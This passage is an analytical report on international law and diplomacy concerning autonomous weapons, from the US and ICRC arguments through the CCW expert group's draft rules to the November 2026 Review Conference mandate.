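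*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (United States, 2018) argued that autonomy and precision were already protecting civilians. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. A more accurate bomb can also carry a smaller warhead. Guns that automatically shoot down incoming mortar rounds give commanders time to consider a response instead of firing back at once. These are real benefits, but the guided bombs are weak evidence for autonomous weapons because a person chose the bridge as the target. The defensive guns are a better example because they select the incoming shells themselves, but shells are unusually easy to tell apart from civilians.

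The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) deals with the harder case, in which the commander does not know the specific target when activating the weapon. It compares this to placing anti-tank mines in a mountain pass, which armies can do lawfully without knowing which tank will set them off. On this view, a commander respects distinction by aiming at potential military objectives with a weapon reliable enough to hit them, and respects proportionality if the risk to civilians from activating it is not excessive. The commander must also take feasible precautions, such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms. The United States concluded that existing law was a comprehensive framework and needed only good testing, training and legal review to work.

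### Judging every strike at activation

The ICRC set out the most developed form of the opposing argument in its October 2025 position paper, which it reissued that December with minor revisions. It agrees with the United States that the law binds people, not machines. But it objects that users must make every legal judgement before activating the weapon, when they probably will not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. They must therefore satisfy themselves that *all* possible strikes would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for any change they could reasonably foresee.

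The two sides also disagree about what counts as an attack. The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, much as CCW rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The United States had already argued in 2019 that activation might be only part of an attack, or no attack at all. If each engagement is an attack, each must be lawful on its own facts, whereas treating a whole deployment as one attack gives a commander more room to set some civilian losses against the advantage of the operation.

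The ICRC's argument is strongest on surrender. Soldiers have no single agreed way to give up. Belgium and France take a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to talk. To a sensor, a man putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look much like a man about to shoulder it, and a wounded soldier may crawl toward the enemy for help. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, long after the user's last decision. The ICRC adds that releasing such weapons in swarms could amount to a denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors.

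A machine that hunts individuals at close range for hours gives them many more chances to surrender than artillery does, and it may not detect a surrender. A defender of such machines can answer that artillery cannot accept a surrender either. The Protocol protects an enemy whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of action, and a gunner ten kilometres away may be unable to tell. But a shell lands within a minute or so of the decision to fire, at a place someone chose. Arkin himself listed the recognition of people who are out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges".

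Objects raise the same difficulty in a milder form. A warship is a military objective by nature and will probably still be one when the weapon finds it. A civilian lorry that soldiers have requisitioned is a military objective only while they use it, and a weapon looking for such lorries may strike similar ones carrying fleeing families. The ICRC concludes that it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that autonomous weapons strike only military objectives unless these are military by nature. This seems right for a week-long patrol but too strong for every case. If reliable intelligence shows that the only vehicles on a closed road in the next ten minutes are carrying ammunition, the user can judge them in advance almost as well as a pilot could. Even the philosopher Sparrow, who finds autonomous targeting unethical, accepts in *Robots and respect* that the case for it in restricted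 domains is stronger than its opponents have acknowledged.

Proportionality depends on facts that a weapon's user may not have. Destroying a mobile radar may harm nobody if it is in a field but dozens of people if it is beside a clinic, and the military value of destroying it may fall sharply once the air raid it threatened is over. The ICRC allows a commander who sends several loitering munitions against one air-defence system to weigh each strike as part of the whole attack. If the strikes are not connected in this way, the commander must weigh each one separately.

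The best reply is that Article 51 of the treaty prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, which sounds less strict than a duty to clear every possible strike. Commanders have always acted on estimates. The ICRC's own qualification, that users must account for *reasonably foreseeable* changes, brings the two standards closer. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a user can leave unknown and still rely on an estimate. In a desert, a user may know enough to say that no likely strike would endanger civilians, but in a city, a user who knows only that the average strike does little harm would know almost nothing about the risk of a strike beside a clinic.

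People can fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack only if they can find out that it has gone wrong and still stop it. Some autonomous weapons act too fast for this, or out of contact with their users. The ICRC holds that choosing such a weapon does not excuse the user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a supervised drone could do the same job and leave time to call off the strike, the user may have to choose it. A shell in flight is comparable, since nobody can recall it either, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But the comparison helps less the longer a weapon searches, because more can change. The American papers come close to the ICRC's position, stating that it might be feasible, depending on the circumstances, to monitor a weapon and stop it if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

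### A weapon that is right 98 per cent of the time

A hypothetical example shows why a weapon's surroundings matter as much as the weapon itself. An army sends a loitering weapon over a rural district to destroy supply trucks. The weapon detects 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. During its flight it examines 10 military and 200 civilian trucks, once each.

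On average it will strike 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 military trucks and 0.02 × 200 = 4 civilian ones. About 30 per cent of its strikes (4 out of 13.5) therefore hit civilian trucks, even though it spares 98 per cent of them. In general, if the weapon detects a share *d* of *M* military vehicles and mistakes a share *f* of *C* civilian vehicles for military ones, the civilian share of its strikes is *fC* / (*fC* + *dM*). This share can be high even when *f* is low, if civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones.

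The table changes one condition at a time, except in the fourth row. All the figures are invented.

| Conditions | Military vehicles | Civilian trucks | Military vehicles struck | Civilian trucks struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, one day | 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
| One supply road, one day | 8 | 40 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Whole district, only the two hours when a convoy is due | 10 | 25 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
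| One supply road, the same two hours | 8 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Whole district, one day, tanks only, with *f* at 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Whole district, a second day with no new military trucks | 10 | 400 | 9.5 | 8 | 46% |

Limits on area and time keep civilians out of the weapon's sight. A limit on target type makes errors rarer, because few lorries look like tanks. If the trucks came by in random order, a limit of five strikes would reduce the number of civilian trucks hit from 4 to about 1.5, but the civilian share of the trucks hit would stay near 30 per cent. All these estimates depend on the traffic. If families began to flee along the supply road during those two hours, the fourth row would no longer apply, and only someone watching could stop the weapon.

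Now suppose that pilots doing the same job would mistake 5 per cent of civilian trucks for targets and hit ten of them. Arkin's comparison would favour the machine. The American research organisation CNA (2018) might agree, having urged the CCW to focus on reducing unintended engagements instead of on processes such as human control. The ICRC would still call the first deployment an indiscriminate attack, because the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

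The ICRC's conclusion is more convincing here. Since the pilots would do worse, the army should not send them either. The United States is right that accidents and malfunctions do not in themselves violate the law of war, but a commander who knows the error rate and the traffic expects to hit four civilian trucks, so hitting them would not be an accident. The American test would probably rule out this deployment too, since the result depends on how often a system gives false alarms, whether other intelligence supports its assessment and how urgent the decision is. But the United States named no acceptable rate, and a government that thought 30 per cent too high might accept 5 or 10 per cent.

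### The eleven guiding principles

The GGE did not resolve these arguments. In 2018 it agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles, and in August 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh. In the final list, reproduced by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the GGE affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including lethal autonomous ones, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions on their use, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". It also said that states should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, review new weapons for legality, and consider the risks of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

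Other principles reflect the concerns of states that opposed a ban. One is that states should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL, and another is that they should avoid hampering peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The last is that the CCW, which seeks to balance military necessity and humanitarian considerations, is an appropriate forum.

Under the principle added in 2019, "human–machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. Most states had wanted to refer to human control, but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted that the group remove "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that France, Russia and Britain also objected to the phrase. The accepted wording makes the "quality and extent" of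 the interaction depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. It would cover both a person who approves each strike and one who only sets the weapon's limits in advance.

States did not define the weapons either. India wanted to include the ability to learn or redefine a mission as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru thought this too restrictive. Russia denied that autonomy was a key characteristic of autonomous weapons. The principles prohibit no weapon, set no limits on targets, area or duration, and create no new legal obligations. They also do not address whether existing law is clear enough.

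The group Article 36 (2019) noted that France and Germany soon presented the list as a political declaration. In November 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed the principles by consensus, but they could not agree to begin a formal process toward a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association.

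## From guiding principles to draft rules, 2020 to 2026

The guiding principles of 2019 did not prohibit any weapons. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments agree a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the types of target, for example allowing only objects that are military objectives by nature. Armies would also have to keep these weapons away from civilians and supervise them closely enough to switch them off in time.

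Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and restrictions the two-tier approach, but their proposals differ on what belongs in each tier. In 2022 seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Hardly any general wants such weapons, so this ban would have restricted armies little. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict them more, because it also covers weapons under firm human command.

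### Two mandates from the CCW

The CCW's parties review the treaty about every five years. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, supporters of a new treaty wanted to open negotiations. The United States preferred a non-binding code of conduct and Russia saw no need for new rules, and their opposition prevented consensus. Instead the parties gave the GGE ten more days of meetings, which the United Nations (2022) scheduled for March and July, and told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had lobbied for negotiations, called this mandate ambiguous and said it fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

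In its 2023 report, the GGE agreed that states must not use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL. Where necessary, states should also limit the weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. IHL already forbade such use, so the prohibition did not require any army to change its conduct. Still, Russia and the United States had accepted a rough outline of both tiers, the prohibition and the limits.

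In November 2023 the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Governments could therefore draft rules while disagreeing about whether those rules would be binding.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Meanwhile Austria and other supporters of a treaty had taken the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and dozens of countries outside the CCW can vote. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views and report on them (resolution 78/241). In his report, Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. In 2024 the Assembly asked for open consultations in New York the following year (resolution 79/62). In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete the GGE's set of elements with a view to future negotiations (resolution 80/57).

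Each draft goes to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, and some weeks later to the full Assembly. The same governments sit in both, but attendance varies and some change their votes. The counts below show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
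| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Six states, including Russia and the United States |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | No vote reported by 5 December | |

The 2026 figure comes from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The most important change over the four years was the United States' shift from voting for the first two resolutions to voting against the third.

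Assembly resolutions of this kind can instruct the Secretary-General to write a report or convene a meeting, but for states they are recommendations and cannot oblige them to give up a weapon. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that resolutions may provide evidence of customary law, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. The resolutions of 2023 to 2025 provide little such evidence, because a government that votes for talks has not said that any weapon is unlawful.

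But the Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. It also convened the conference that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The talks covered subjects that fit poorly into a treaty on weapons of war, such as police use of autonomous weapons, the risk that armed groups will acquire them, and human rights law. The participants drafted no rules. Russia continued to oppose a second forum, telling other CCW parties in September 2026 that discussing the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive. Its statement appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which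 is not an official record.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch diplomat who chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026, gave the group a draft known as the rolling text and revised it after each round of comments. The July 2024 version defined the weapons much as the ICRC does, by their ability to select and engage targets unaided. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the campaign group Article 36, reproduces that version.

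By December 2025 the draft definition also required the weapon to be able to *identify* the target. This requirement could exclude a weapon whose user had identified the target beforehand. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still counted as autonomous if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if it damaged only objects. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition and human control as the main unresolved disagreements.

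According to the UN's automatic transcript, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind the final wording on 4 September 2026. The test was what a system "is capable of" doing, and the GGE had considered and rejected tests based on its designed purpose or primary function. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself therefore meets the test, even if its maker designed it mainly for reconnaissance.

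In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. A munition sent to find any air-defence radar in a district would be an autonomous weapon, because the system decides which radar to strike. A munition sent against one formation that an officer has already identified would seem to fall outside the definition. But many munitions could do both, so a test based on capability would include them even when an officer used them against a single formation. The text allows states to revise the definition later.

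### Old rules and new ones

Much of the December 2025 text restates Additional Protocol I. The table compares its main provisions with the Protocol.

| Provision of the December 2025 text | Closest rule in Additional Protocol I | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| No use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL | Articles 35 and 51 | Nothing of substance |
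| No use if the effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | Article 51, on effects the attacker cannot limit | An explicit duty to anticipate |
| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Article 36, which requires only a review | A rule for makers and sellers, with an exception for training and countermeasures |
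| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Articles 51 and 57, which assume human decisions | An express requirement, with a list of measures |
| Legal review, including of significant modifications | Article 36 | Modifications, and states outside the Protocol |
| Testing, training, and measures against bias | No express rule on testing or bias | Most of the content |

The ban on unanticipated effects follows largely from existing law, since nobody can judge whether expected harm is excessive without some idea of what the weapon will do. Stating the ban separately still helps, because it can be applied without first estimating the number of deaths. If an army has tested a targeting system only in open country and cannot say how it will behave in a city, the draft rule forbids using it there, though the same system could remain lawful at sea.

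Under the measures for human control, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning, and that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself. Additional Protocol I requires feasible precautions but lists none of these measures. They would address several of the concerns about learning software and long patrols, though an army could comply with them without approving each strike.

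The December text called for testing the weapons in realistic simulations of the environments where armies expect to use them, and for states to counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But the control measures, reviews and tests were all worded with "should", while the outright prohibitions on use mostly repeated existing law. The chief exception was the rule on manufacture and transfer, under which states "shall refrain" from making or selling weapons that cannot comply.

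### From the July draft to the September text

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The July draft kept the prohibitions and the detailed measures for control. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

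On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the rule on manufacture and transfer. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did so because some delegations could not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. He kept the requirements of predictability and reliability but clarified them to try to satisfy critics. South Korea, Canada and France said they could accept the revised draft. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions, and Austria and Brazil regretted losing the manufacturing rule.

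More deletions followed the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text behind closed doors. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), an advocate's account, lists what disappeared:

- references to the design and development of the weapons;
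- obligations under international law other than IHL;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The GGE adopted the result by consensus. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, but the report is dated the 4th because the chair had formally stopped the clock.

The loss of the reference to design and development matters most for states outside Additional Protocol I, because Article 36 does not oblige them to review weapons under development. The loss of the reference to predictability is serious but only partial. In his summary to the CCW's parties, in den Bosch said that the measures for reducing risk still rested on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects. He also said that human control serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be broader than IHL.

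IANS also reports the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. If this was the clause in the December text, the newspaper's description makes it sound stricter than it was. That clause required a human to assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the targeting functions, and a commander could have done so before activation.

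Governments interpret even the surviving clauses differently. Turkey told the GGE that every "must" in the text reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only to the extent that it was already bound. It denied that human judgement and control set a new standard or required constant human control. A text adopted on this understanding is useful as a list of agreed subjects, but it gives a court little reason to find that states have accepted new law.

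### The ICRC's two additions

Under the December text, states would have had to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", a phrase that Additional Protocol I does not define and that the ICRC read as a limit to military objectives by nature. The July draft dropped this restriction. In August the ICRC asked the GGE to restore the limit in clearer words. It also asked for a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted words echo the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Under the proposed ban, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with a crew inside, because its target profile would be the tank.

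Besides the danger to civilians and to surrendering or wounded soldiers, the ICRC feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire machines designed to target people. The GGE's September drafts contained neither addition.

Russia's objection to new rules applies to both. Russia told the CCW's parties that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Governments that think existing law suffices can also point out that Additional Protocol I permits attacks on enemy soldiers and on civilian objects that the enemy has put to military use. The ICRC accepts that its proposals go beyond existing law.

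Under the proposals, an army could not send an autonomous weapon against a bridge that enemy armour was about to cross, even if the bridge stood in empty desert. An army fighting insurgents who had no tanks or radars might have almost no targets it could attack with one. This would limit armies less than it first appears, because soldiers could still strike the same bridge or insurgents with weapons they aimed themselves. The rules would hamper them most where jamming cut the link to remotely piloted drones, but jamming would also prevent anyone from calling off an autonomous drone there.

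### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the time the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, autonomous weapons had reportedly killed people in Ukraine. The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) described a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

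Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) quoted Swissinfo as putting the number at nearly 100 by November. Guterres asked the conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a binding instrument, as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

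The few opponents included the largest military powers outside China. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia wanted a new mandate that would keep the GGE as a forum for discussion.

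Austria had said in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. The larger European states were more cautious. Britain wanted a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus reached in September. France had stressed that the GGE's text was not a treaty, though it might become the basis of an instrument. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone and supported developing rules within the CCW.

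*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes the drafting. Russia held up the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's operative parts were in brackets, which mark disputed words, and some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

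On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", then to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do so, starting with their sessions in 2027.

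The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Stop Killer Robots called the result the lowest common denominator, and Løvold called it a failure to launch negotiations. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported no firm commitment to rein in the weapons, which was closer to the critics' view.

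The critics attach too much importance to the verb in the mandate. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments finished a binding treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, which could be a protocol or a political declaration. The Geneva mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023, which covered only "possible measures" and then "elements", because the experts must now produce a whole text. Any party can still block that text, however, or agree to it only as a declaration. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as others did for mines and cluster munitions.
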